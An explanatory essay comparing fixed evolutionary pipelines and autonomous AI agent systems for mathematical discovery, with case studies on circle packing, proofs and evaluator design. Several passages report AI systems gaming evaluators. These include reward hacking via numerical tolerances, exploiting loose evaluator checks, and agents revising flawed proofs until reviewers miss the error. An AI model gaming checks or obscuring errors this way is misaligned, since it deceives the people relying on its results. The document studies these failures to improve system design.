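# Free-ranging AI agents or fixed pipelines in mathematical discovery

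## What a scaffold decides and what an agent can decide

Mathematicians and AI researchers now use language models to find new mathematical objects and to prove open theorems. A language model on its own only continues a text. To work on a problem for hours, it needs a program that assembles its prompts, runs its code, keeps its files and determines when to stop. Researchers call this program a scaffold, or in some papers a harness. They call the model an agent when it acts over many steps with tools such as code execution, files and web search.

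Scaffolds differ in how much their designers decide in advance. In a fixed pipeline, the designers set the order of the steps and the model carries out some of them. A common kind in mathematics is evolutionary search, a loop in which fixed rules select earlier high-scoring candidates, a model modifies them, and a separate program, the evaluator, scores the results. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports running it on 67 problems. Other systems have an orchestrator, a central program or agent that divides the work and assigns it to other agents. In the least structured setup, a researcher gives one agent the problem and an evaluator and lets it decide the rest. Researchers disagree about how much of this structure a capable model needs, and the disagreement is easier to follow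 by looking at who makes each decision.

### Four problems that recur

Much of the evidence comes from construction problems, where the task is to find an explicit object that beats the best known one on a numerical measure.

In the usual test version of circle packing, the goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square of side 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Good solutions reach about 2.636.

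The kissing number of a space is the largest number of non-overlapping spheres that can all touch a central sphere of the same size. It is 6 in the plane, where the spheres are circles, and 12 in three-dimensional space. The exact value in eleven dimensions was still unknown in 2025, when AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 592 to 593.

A finite-field Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction of a space with finitely many points. The coordinates of those points might be, for example, the remainders 0 to p − 1 on division by a prime p. Mathematicians try to make the set as small as possible, and they usually want an infinite family, meaning one formula that gives a valid set for infinitely many primes.

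The goal in Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference, taken as a number from the first set minus one from the second, occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 2} and {3, 4} produces the difference −2 twice, while {1, 4} and {2, 3} produces no difference more than once. As n grows, the lowest achievable count for the most common difference, divided by n, approaches a constant, and any suitable step function gives an upper bound on that constant. AlphaEvolve's bound was 0.380924. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) later lowered it to 0.38086945 in *Can Coding Agents Optimize Algorithms Autonomously?*

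### One packing task, step by step

*CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) splits each round of improvement into four steps: retrieve, propose, evaluate and update. The system first assembles a working context from its memory of earlier attempts. It then proposes a candidate solution y for the task x. The evaluator E returns a score s and feedback f, so that E(x, y) = (s, f), and the system updates its memory. Every system in this field goes through these steps in some form. For the 26 circles, the decisions are as follows.

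| Step | Fixed evolutionary pipeline | Free agent |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Preset rules choose which earlier packing program the model sees and will modify | The agent chooses which earlier attempts, notes or outside material to read |
| Propose | The model writes a changed program, typically in a single pass | The agent writes, runs and repairs drafts, and may drop the method altogether |
| Evaluate | The loop sends each new program to the evaluator | The agent decides when to test a draft and when to submit it; people still write the evaluator |
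| Update | Preset rules store, rank and delete programs | The agent decides what to record for later use |

The rules in the middle column can be elaborate. In the pipeline that *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes, a database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full. A prompt builder then combines the task description, the parent program, some other earlier programs, their scores and instructions for replacing code. *ShinkaEvolve* adds a filter that rejects code too similar to what the search already has, and a rule for choosing which of several language models to call. Setting these rules is a kind of research judgement, which the designers exercised once, before the run, for every problem the system would be given.

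In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma applies such a loop to circle packing. The starting program put one large circle in the centre and two rings around it. By generation 10 the code used a tighter hexagonal ring with tuned radii, and later it used staggered rows. The final program used SLSQP, a standard routine for optimisation under constraints, to find all the centres and radii instead of specifying a pattern.

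Liu and colleagues gave the same problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a description, a naive arrangement scoring 0.96 and an evaluation script. They supplied no population of programs and no selection rule. The agent chose to combine simulated annealing, a randomised search method, with linear programming. It reached 2.50 and stopped of its own accord. One of the researchers then told it that the record was 2.6359 and that it could do better. The agent reached 2.555 by trying many starting points, then got stuck near 2.57. It launched four experiments in parallel, one of them a web search, and found a GitHub discussion in which somebody had used SLSQP to optimise centres and radii jointly. It reached 2.619 with that idea and 2.63598844 with long chains of small perturbations. The whole run took 16.6 hours.

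Both routes arrived at the same optimiser, one through successive edits to code and the other partly through reading. Comparing them is a good way to show what a scaffold decides and what an agent can decide, but a poor test of which works better, because the agent had web access and a human prompt.

During its run, the agent noticed that one of its methods was gaining score by exploiting numerical tolerances, which made the packings slightly invalid, and it corrected the problem. Researchers call this kind of exploit reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score without doing what the task was meant to require. Nothing in the middle column corresponds to the agent's correction. A plain evolutionary loop would have kept the higher-scoring method and bred new candidates from it.

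Agents' freedom is also relative. CORAL's agents, which beat fixed search using the same model in tests by Qu and colleagues, still work inside a scaffold. They submit through a single command, which runs a grader whose code they cannot see. Their instructions recommend a cycle of planning, editing and evaluating, with one idea per submission. Reminders prompt them to write a reflection after each evaluation, organise the shared notes after every ten, and consider a new direction after five without improvement. The agents control the content and timing of their work. On circle packing, they ran their code locally before every submission, though Qu and colleagues caution that this finding rests on fewer than thirty attempts.

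### Autonomy from the scaffold and autonomy from people

The table is about autonomy from the scaffold, meaning how many research decisions the agent makes instead of the program around it. Autonomy from people means how little human help the agent gets during the work. A system can have a lot of one kind and very little of the other.

Aletheia, a proof-writing system from Google DeepMind, works largely independently of people but has little autonomy from its scaffold. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which one component generates a solution, a second verifies it and a third revises it, until the verifier approves or the attempts run out. The system's designers fixed that cycle. Within it, and without human intervention in the mathematics, Aletheia computed a family of constants in arithmetic geometry that specialists had worked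 out only in some cases. People posed the question for three types of group in turn and wrote the paper.

The reverse case is everyday practice for many programmers. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) calls it "AI as Collaborator". No pipeline constrains the coding agent, which reads the project, decides how to implement something, runs it and reacts to what happens. A person reviews each result and assigns the next task.

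AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. A single run needs no human involvement, but a person must first supply a problem statement, a starting program and an evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues report that this preparation usually takes up to a few hours per problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts working over many months to find the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The few hours cover the initial set-up, whereas the months went into repeatedly correcting the goal, which is easy to leave out of a claim about autonomy.

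A small hint can improve results a lot. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on Nikodym sets, close relatives of Kakeya sets, in a plane over a field with q elements. Without hints, it found sets with on the order of q log q fewer points than the whole plane, which has q². When they told it that a reduction of about q^(3/2) was possible, it immediately began finding reductions of that order. Nearly the same intervention restarted Claude Code on the circles, so this kind of help has worked on both a fixed loop and a free agent.

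Several groups have published scales of autonomy. Zimmer and colleagues count five levels:

- at level 0 the researcher uses no AI
- at level 1 a chatbot answers questions
- at level 2 the AI writes code or text but does not run it
- at level 3 the coding agent carries out one assigned task after another
- at level 4 it works through a research plan for hours or days without waiting for a person between experiments.

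Their level 4 has more written rules than level 3, such as changing one variable per experiment and beginning with quick sanity checks. The scaffold is stricter so that the human can be less involved, which is reason enough to distinguish an agent's autonomy from the human from its autonomy from the scaffold.

Feng and colleagues rate results with a letter and a number. The letter shows who did the mathematics: H for primarily human work, C for a collaboration in which both sides were essential, and A for results whose core content came from the AI without essential human intervention. The number shows significance: 0 for negligible novelty, 1 for minor novelty, 2 for publishable research, 3 for a major advance and 4 for a landmark breakthrough. They rated the constants A2, and a solution to one of Erdős's open problems A1. The scale in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) runs from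 0 to 5 and emphasizes the choice of question. A level 3 system runs experiments within a question somebody else has defined. A level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a domain that people have set. A system identifies important problems for itself only at level 5.

All three scales chiefly track what people do. An A2 theorem could come from a rigid loop or from an agent with an empty folder and a free hand. To grade the scaffold itself one needs a different ladder, and Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, built one, for the task of selecting training data rather than for mathematics. From loosest to tightest, its rungs are:

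1. an open instruction with the task, the constraints and the commands for testing
2. the same, plus a list of strategies the agent may consider
3. the same open task, plus summaries of published methods it may consult
4. a binding rule that the agent justify every change with concrete evidence, a hypothesis and an expected effect
5. a binding rule that it choose a published method in every round, adapt it in code and validate the result.

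Even on the fifth rung the agent picks the method, so a fully scripted pipeline would sit one rung higher. AlphaEvolve and Aletheia belong on that higher rung, Liu and colleagues' set-up belongs at the bottom, and CORAL belongs a little above it. In Kang and colleagues' tests, stricter rules did not always improve scores. The optional aids left the best score no higher than the open instruction's 34.0. The fifth rung raised the best score to 34.9, while the fourth lowered the average from 33.7 to 32.9. The content of a rule evidently matters as well as its strictness, but the binding conditions combined several ingredients, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of each one.

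### Which discoveries a program can score

How much a scaffold can take over depends on what sort of discovery its designers want, because an automatic loop needs an automatic judge.

Such a loop is well suited to finding better constructions. For the kissing number, Georgiev and colleagues placed the centres of unit spheres at distance 2 from the origin and added a penalty of 2 − d for every pair of centres a distance d apart with d less than 2. A total of zero means the arrangement is valid, and the total falls smoothly as the spheres separate, so partial progress improves the score. A valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that 593 fit, but failing to find one with 594, however many times the search is run, does not prove that none exists.

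That second claim needs a proof, and proving a stated problem is another kind of discovery. A program can judge a proof if a person or an AI system writes it in a formal language such as Lean. Lean is a programming language and proof checker. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and the computer verifies that every step follows from definitions, axioms and results it has already checked. Many of those results come from a shared library called mathlib. A pass means that the argument proves the theorem as written in Lean. It doesn't establish that the theorem matches the original problem, a property called statement fidelity. Lean can also show where a faulty proof fails, but it doesn't measure how close the attempt came, so evolutionary search has much less information to guide it.

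Infinite families of constructions need both a numerical score and a proof check. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve in what they call generalizer mode to write one program that constructs Kakeya sets for every prime, and scored it by the average size of its sets over many large primes. A good average is evidence about the primes tested but doesn't guarantee the result for others. For one three-dimensional construction, Google DeepMind's reasoning system Deep Think therefore wrote a general proof and a formula for the size, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. The translation was possible because the proof was elementary enough for mathlib to contain everything it needed.

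The automatic judge cannot assess whether a new question or a generalisation is worthwhile. Erdős problem 1051 concerns a series built from products of two neighbouring terms of a sequence. Aletheia solved it as stated. Mathematicians then extended the result to products of any fixed number of neighbouring terms and asked Deep Think for a "meaningful, interesting generalization". It suggested giving each factor its own exponent and offered a heuristic argument. The mathematicians weakened a hypothesis further and completed the proof. Lean could in principle certify the final theorem, but not that the exponents were worth adding. Feng and colleagues hold that only experts in the particular area can judge significance.

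The term "open-ended" obscures this difference. Qu and colleagues apply it to tasks whose best answer is unknown but whose answers a program can score, such as circle packing. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, reserve it for tasks with no well-defined measure of progress. To score their agents, they hid the findings of three published machine-learning papers and counted how many of the roughly ten findings per paper the agents rediscovered. This method works only where human researchers have already decided what was worth finding. For two other tasks without such a paper, Du and Chung had to read the agents' reports and pick out the interesting findings themselves.

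## The case for fixed pipelines, assigned roles and tight evaluators

Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues point out in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) that an AI system can write a twenty-page proof attempt in minutes, which a human expert may then need days to check. Researchers who favour structure start from this imbalance. They expect most of a model's attempts on a hard problem to fail, so they make failures easier to detect by having an evaluator score every candidate or by adding a second agent whose only job is to find mistakes. They are also wary of letting the model choose what to work on next, because a search that keeps improving its current best candidate soon stops finding anything new.

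### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The approach goes back to FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Georgiev and colleagues explain its main idea with a problem about graphs. The goal is to connect as many pairs of 50 points as possible by lines, without making a triangle or a closed circuit of four lines. An ordinary local search starts with a random graph, adds or removes a line, and keeps the change if the result is better. FunSearch instead makes small changes to a Python program that builds the graph, and a language model writes each change.

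A model call takes far more computation than moving one line. The method can still be worthwhile because good mathematical objects often have short descriptions in code, as the best graph in this example does. The many mediocre graphs in which an ordinary search gets stuck may have no such description, so a search among programs tends to avoid them. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. Google DeepMind (2025) describes this as the first time that functions written by language models had helped discover new, provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem.

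AlphaEvolve is the successor, and Georgiev and colleagues set out how the two differ:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model edits | One Python function, 10 to 20 lines at most | A whole file in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Model calls in a run | Millions | Thousands |
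| What the model sees | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, further context and feedback |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present the system as an autonomous pipeline of language models that improve an algorithm by editing its code directly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) breaks the pipeline into steps:

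1. A person writes the instructions, a starting program and the evaluator.
2. The system draws an earlier program from its database and combines it with material from a pool of prompts.
3. A language model writes a modification. Google DeepMind uses its fast model, Gemini Flash, to cover many ideas and its stronger one, Gemini Pro, to supply deeper ones.
4. The system compiles the new program, runs it and has the evaluator score it.
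5. The system ranks the results and returns only the best correct programs to the database, where they can become parents in turn.

The first step happens once and the rest repeat. The language model controls only step 3, but there it can abandon the parent's algorithm and combine rules of thumb, numerical optimisation and SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of yes-or-no conditions can all hold at once).

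### One case or a general rule

When scoring takes very little compute, brute force can still outperform a method that needs a model call for every candidate. Georgiev and colleagues address this with a "search mode", in which the model writes a program that searches for a good object instead of one that outputs it directly. The evaluator runs each program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. One slow model call can then start a fast computation over millions of candidates.

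Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve it. Programs that search widely may do best early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments may do better later. Several such programs often contribute to the final record, which makes it hard to interpret how the search got there, though anyone can still study the resulting object.

Generalizer mode, in which one program has to cover every case, is harder. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve its best earlier solutions only for small problem sizes, which seems to have encouraged simpler underlying ideas. A designer can enforce that restriction, but an agent with free access to its own files might never impose it on itself.

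### What the fixed rules contribute

The clearest example of early rejection saving computing comes from outside mathematics. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) applies OpenEvolve to rules for what a language model should drop from its working memory. Each new program must pass a series of tests to enter the archive. In a run of 1,500 iterations, about 12% of programs survived, and the series used about an eighth of the computing needed to evaluate every program fully. An eighth is close to 12%, so the estimate includes almost no computing for the early tests.

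Diversity depends on two further devices. Designers divide the programs into "islands" that evolve separately and periodically exchange some of their best members. Within each island, a method called MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as code length and difference from the other programs, and keeps only the best program in each cell. A long, unusual program with a mediocre score therefore survives until a better one falls in the same cell. According to *RankEvolve* (2026), the grid is there because a search that always modified its best candidate would quickly stagnate. AlphaEvolve draws on both devices, though *ThetaEvolve* notes that Novikov and colleagues give few details.

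*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another island-based loop, which beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems under matched configurations and budgets. All three systems are fixed loops, so the result is good evidence that some fixed rules work better than others, but it doesn't test them against free-ranging agents.

Mixing cheap and expensive models can also help. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On an inequality about how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one but still beat the published bound for a few dollars. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included some cheap ones, possibly because weaker models suggest different approaches. But on the harder problem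 of Nikodym sets, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

Across the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) observes that most of these problems involve tightening an upper or lower bound on some number. That study used OpenEvolve to look for bijections, which are rules that match the members of two sets one to one, and found them still hard to discover. Its scores came partly from tests and partly from a language model's judgement. Georgiev and colleagues think experts using traditional methods could have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements, and they recommend it for finding the right combination of standard ideas, not for problems that need a deep new one.

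They also found the system exploiting loopholes in its evaluators. For instance, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive only at sample points, the search can produce one that is negative between them. A gap like this can misdirect an entire run. Evaluators therefore need to be tight, and people have to tighten them.

### Separate roles for writing and checking

An informal proof has no smooth score, so designers of proof-writing systems give the evaluator's job to another agent. Feng and colleagues built Aletheia around the observation that a language model can recognise flaws in a finished solution that it overlooked while writing it, if the scaffold separates the solution from the reasoning that led to it. They suggest that the model may miss these flaws at first because training rewards guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong answer look more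 probable than it is.

Aletheia follows a fixed cycle of generating, verifying and revising, but its models choose the method of proof, decide what to look up and judge whether an argument passes, so they can still take unexpected approaches. Aletheia computed certain constants in arithmetic geometry using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the specialists who had raised the question.

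Feng and colleagues tested the loop on 30 olympiad-level problems. Without any tools, Aletheia scored 93%. Deep Think, running on the same base model, scored lower at every amount of computation they tried, including amounts larger than Aletheia's. They could not control Aletheia's computation precisely, and 30 problems is a small set. Still, the two systems shared a base model and Aletheia did better even when Deep Think used more computation, so this is unusually direct evidence that separate roles help.

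The loop also lets the system give up on a problem. On a second set, of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. A mathematician with little time for checking may well prefer that to a full set of answers with many more errors. The verifier is weaker on references. After training in web search, the system invented far fewer papers, but it could still cite a real paper for a result that the paper does not contain.

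Other groups have arrived at similar designs. *Danus* (2026) states that most agents for research mathematics contain some loop of generating, verifying and revising. Feng and colleagues cite work by Huang and Yang in which a hand-built solver and verifier raised models from three companies to gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

*QED* (2026) makes the engineering argument most explicitly. Its developers first tried Claude Code and two similar coding agents on research-level proofs, using a single prompt and no structured checking. They identified how these attempts failed, then built a multi-agent system with every design choice addressing one of the failures. QED solved five of the 18 research projects they tried. However, a single prompt with unchecked output is a weak baseline, and a free agent that runs for days and tests its own work would be a fairer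 comparison.

### Google's AI co-mathematician

The AI co-mathematician of Zheng and colleagues has a larger organisation. The user talks to a project coordinator, an agent that assigns each goal to one or more "workstreams". Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can create sub-agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs with Deep Think. The agents share files and message one another.

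The fixed parts are mostly conditions for moving to the next stage. The user must approve the research question and the goals before work starts. A coding agent cannot mark its code as finished until the tests pass and a reviewer agent accepts both the code and the expected test values. A workstream's report is complete only when every AI reviewer has approved it. If a coordinator cannot satisfy the reviewers, it reports the problem upwards, and the system shows the user that the work is unfinished. Between these checkpoints, the agents decide which searches and computations to run, in what order, and when to change direction.

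The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. One can describe a group by a list of generators and a list of equations between them. The problem is whether every finite group has a finite description of this kind in which deleting any one equation makes the group infinite.

The system started one workstream to prove this and another to disprove it. A coordinator had a coding agent search for descriptions without the property, found two, and worked out a general way to produce more. It recognised that these did not settle the question, since a group has many descriptions, and sent a report for review with a sharper conjecture. During the review, one agent spotted a method that could prove the original statement. The coordinator switched to that method and wrote up a proof, but a reviewer found a flaw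 in it. Lackenby read the rejected draft, saw a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and knew how to fill the gap.

The reviewers helped develop the argument as well as filter attempts. One supplied the main idea, and another raised an objection that showed Lackenby exactly where his help was needed. He could read the draft only because the system keeps failed attempts.

Zheng and colleagues also report that the AI co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, against 19% for its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, a research group, ran the test and entered the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. Three of the 23 had not been solved by any system that Epoch AI had tested before. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel branches, the compulsory reviews and the tools, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that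 of extra computation. The base model ran in Epoch AI's standard scaffold with a limit on tokens, while the AI co-mathematician had 48 hours per problem and no limit on model calls.

Compulsory review can also fail. Sometimes an agent that cannot repair an argument keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer notice the error, which leaves a flawed proof whose error is hard for people to spot too. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with every round of revision and rejection. Zheng and colleagues call the first failure relatively rare, and early users have learned to recognise the second.

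### MMAT and its eleven problems

When reviewers tend to miss the same errors as the author, one possible remedy is to send parts of a proof to different companies' models for blind checking. The MechMath Agent Team (MMAT) has a tool for this, and its division of labour is the most elaborate of these systems. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three main agents. One writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language, one translates them into Lean and one manages a knowledge base. The proof-writing agent has 12 specialist roles under it. A Sketcher divides the problem into lemmas, a Generator writes proofs, a Verifier audits them and a Counterexample Hunter tries to refute intermediate claims. If a proof fails, a Regulator works out whether the fault lies in a step, a lemma or a definition.

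An orchestrator connects the roles with a graph of task dependencies and a ledger of each task's owner and status. Only the orchestrator can change the ledger. Each agent can write only in its own folder, and agents exchange finished files instead of conversation. These fixed rules prevent agents from altering each other's work or reporting progress they have not made. Another program keeps a copy of each theorem statement in Lean, so no agent can quietly weaken the statement to make the proof pass. The models decide how to split up a problem, which branches to pursue in parallel and whether to repair a failed step or return to the plan.

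One of MMAT's problems comes from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. It asks whether every non-negative whole number n has the form

n = x(x + 1)/2 + y(3y + 1)/2 + z(5z + 1)/2

for non-negative whole numbers x, y and z. The number 12, for example, is 1 + 0 + 11. MMAT proved that the answer is yes, with 137 sub-agents. The plan was to reduce difficult cases step by step to easier ones, and at first the system tried to show that a finite summary of each case determines the whole route. Analysis and computation showed that this was false. The Regulator replaced it with a weaker aim, that every case becomes easier within a bounded number of steps, and after several more repairs the proof succeeded.

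The Lean version is more than 3,500 lines long. The translating agent's first draft assumed too much of the computer calculation, and a reviewer agent sent it back. Two explicit assumptions remain in the final version: a classical theorem and the result of a large finite computation.

Cao and colleagues report 11 problems solved during two months in which they and their collaborators used MMAT. Human mathematicians contributed to most of the solutions, which fits the system's description as a "co-pilot". In work on multiplying polynomials with few terms, MMAT found a flaw in a published probability argument and gave a counterexample. People and agents then rebuilt the result together. Case studies like these show specialist roles catching real errors, but not how many a single agent with the same models would have caught.

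### Two results from late 2026

Multi-agent systems produced two of the most striking proofs of late 2026, but their developers have released much less about how they work.

The first concerns the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. In some number systems, factorisation into primes is not unique, and an algebraic object called the class group measures how badly uniqueness fails. In 1984, Cohen and Lenstra predicted, for each odd prime ℓ, the average number of elements in the class group whose ℓ-th power is the identity. For the systems built from square roots of negative numbers, the predicted average is 2. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that mathematicians proved the case ℓ = 3 in 1971 but had proved no other case since. Google DeepMind has now proved the case ℓ = 5.

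The agent system Cogentic found the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided it and also used Aletheia 2, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). Cogentic also wrote the Lean version from start to finish, as 新智元 reports. Radar Digital says that Cogentic coordinates multiple agents, but doesn't describe their roles or how they divide the work. A week earlier, Google had released six other papers that Cogentic produced from problem statements with no mathematician involved, as 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*.

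The second is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which is about polynomials in many variables, each 0 or 1. If such a polynomial has low degree, always lies between 0 and 1 and is not nearly constant, then flipping some variable must change its value noticeably on average. Its proof rules out a class of quantum speedups on random inputs that most researchers had not believed in, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*.

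*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI), states that PSI's internal research system ran "instances" of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day, and that Lean accepted the proof. It doesn't disclose how many instances there were, whether they had assigned roles or what made them change direction. Both results show that systems with several agents or model instances can solve famous problems. Neither is evidence for or against fixed roles until the developers describe how their systems were organised.

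### The designers' guesses

All of these systems can be criticized for relying on guesses about how research should proceed, and the designers of the newer ones accept much of this criticism. Zheng and colleagues write that planning a mathematical task in advance is often impossible, because finding the right sequence of steps amounts to solving the problem. Cao and colleagues built MMAT as an alternative to "rigid, hard-coded workflows". Both groups responded by fixing the conditions for accepting a result and letting the agents decide how to reach it. A rule that every reviewer must approve a proof assumes far less about the mathematics than a set order of steps would.

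Evolutionary search has moved in the same direction. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps the islands, the grid and the exchange of good programs between neighbouring islands. Fixed rules still select which programs to offer an island, but an agent there decides whether to look at one and whether to use it to revise or replace its own. Georgiev and colleagues mention a related possibility, letting AlphaEvolve choose its own search settings.

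Some guesses are harder to change because they are built into the evaluator or the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve tends to get the most out of whatever advice it receives while keeping the gist of it. That is a great advantage when the expert is right, but someone has to notice when the expert is wrong. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* observes that the details of an experiment often become clear only once it is under way. The months that AlphaEvolve's users spent correcting their goals are one drawback of a fixed pipeline.

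The best reply to the objection is that people can test a written rule. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on the same inequality with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, between 10 and 100 times each, and found that more threads reach a good construction sooner but use more model calls in total. An agent without a pipeline also works from guesses, but they come from its training and are harder to isolate and change. Claude Code was following such a guess when it stopped work on the 26 circles well short of the record, whereas a fixed loop would have continued until its budget ran out.

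## The case for letting agents choose their own directions

One response to designers' guesses is to let the agents make more of the guesses themselves. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) describes an environment in which several AI agents work on the same problem, sometimes for more than a thousand turns, without a central program directing them. Chung and Du present the environment as a step beyond "rigid pipelines", and they later used it to test whether agents could rediscover the findings of hidden machine-learning papers.

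Chung and Du argue that discovery comes from long and varied exploration. A researcher may read widely, pursue an idea that fails and later use part of it elsewhere. A loop that gives the model a few earlier programs and asks for a change allows little exploration of this kind. Current models can keep a long record of their own work in context, so Chung and Du let each agent choose its actions and develop its own line of research.

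They also expect better models to help an open environment more than a fixed procedure. In an evolutionary loop, a stronger model writes better changes, but it can't choose a better parent program or abandon the plan. An open environment leaves those decisions to the model too, so they should improve as the model does. Google DeepMind's systems give this some support. AlphaEvolve, which lets the model edit more code than FunSearch did, also gains more from a stronger model. But both are fixed loops, so the comparison supports giving the model more freedom within a loop and doesn't show that removing the loop would help.

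### Inside the Station

The version that Du and Chung used in October 2026 runs six agents at a time. Three use Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In each time step, or "tick", every agent receives one message from the environment and returns one response, which can contain free text and several commands.

The environment is divided into rooms, and an agent has to be in a room to use its commands:

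- in the Research Center, agents see the task and describe experiments in ordinary language, and a coding assistant writes and runs the code
- in the Archive Room, they publish papers and read those of other agents
- in the Public Memory Room, they hold open discussions
- in the Mail Room, they write to one another.

Agents also keep private notes. An agent lasts at most 150 ticks, and its successor can inherit its name and notes; the two then belong to one "lineage". The first six agents each get a general research style, such as analytical, creative or empirical. An agent that leaves can write its successor's role.

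New agents spend their first 20 ticks alone, with access to their lineage's records but not to the shared papers or discussions. Like the islands in an evolutionary search, this isolation lets a newcomer develop an idea before it sees the others' work. In the mathematics study of August 2026, agents also had periodic "holidays", when they put their current work aside and received random prompts meant to encourage open-ended thought.

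Suppose an agent called Noesis III joins a Station that is working on circle packing. It might get from an idea to a published paper like this:

1. During its first 20 ticks, it reads the notes of Noesis I and Noesis II and learns that their optimiser kept getting stuck. It tries some alternatives.
2. It gains access to the shared rooms and finds a paper in the archive, by an agent from another lineage, about a different optimiser.
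3. It asks the coding assistant to combine that optimiser with its own lineage's way of choosing starting positions. The report shows that some circles overlap.
4. It writes to the paper's author about the problem and describes the failure in a public discussion, where a third agent suggests a correction.
5. The corrected program gets a better score. Noesis III writes a paper with the method and the evidence, following the standard for publication in its instructions, and other agents can now build on it.
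6. From tick 90 it may leave, after recording what failed and writing a role for Noesis IV.

Chung and Du's circle-packing program came about in much the same way. An agent called Praxis III left its successor, Praxis IV, a letter suggesting that it explore the Verity lineage's linear-programming methods and reproduce a search framework from the Cognito lineage. Praxis IV studied Verity's paper, rebuilt its optimiser and put it into Cognito's framework in place of SLSQP, the routine that both OpenEvolve and Claude Code had ended up using. The new program tries many starting arrangements in parallel and then refines the promising ones. It does both by replacing the difficult packing constraints with a series of linear problems that a computer can solve quickly. The resulting packing beat AlphaEvolve's.

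Chung and Du regard this combination of two lineages' work as direct evidence of an emerging research culture. That reading is generous, because fixed loops can also show a model several earlier programs and get a combination back. But in the Station, the letter also gave Praxis IV advice about which methods to combine, whereas a loop's database mostly supplies code and scores.

### What people still decide

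A user, not the agents, chooses the research problem and describes it in a task statement, along with the available resources, the constraints and the required form of a submission. For the 2025 benchmarks, Chung and Du also wrote the evaluators, supplied simple starting methods for several tasks and kept the test data hidden. The environment's designers decide how long agents last, when they can communicate and which models they run on.

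These limits can affect what the agents find. One task was to design a learning algorithm for Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The agents tried several training methods and concluded that the default worked best. Chung and Du suggest that the 45-minute limit on training may be part of the reason, since it was probably too short for more complex algorithms to do better.

The Station therefore has many rules, but most concern time and communication. The agents decide which question to investigate next and when to give up on a method, so the system has a lot of autonomy from its scaffold even though people define the task.

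### The 2025 benchmarks

Besides circle packing, Chung and Du report four results from biology and machine learning.

| Task | Measure | Station | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining gene-activity data from different experiments | Overall quality, higher is better | 0.5877 | 0.5867 |
| Predicting activity in a zebrafish's brain | Average error, lower is better | 0.02637 | 0.02662 |
| Learning to play Sokoban without a model of the game | Levels solved | 94.9% | 91.1% |
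| Predicting properties of RNA sequences | Average performance | 66.3% | 63.4% |

LLM-Tree-Search, an automated search system from Google, produced the previous best results on the first two tasks, so these tasks come closest to a head-to-head comparison between free agents and a structured search. The margins are small. On the gene data, the Station did better on the two mouse datasets and slightly worse on the four human ones.

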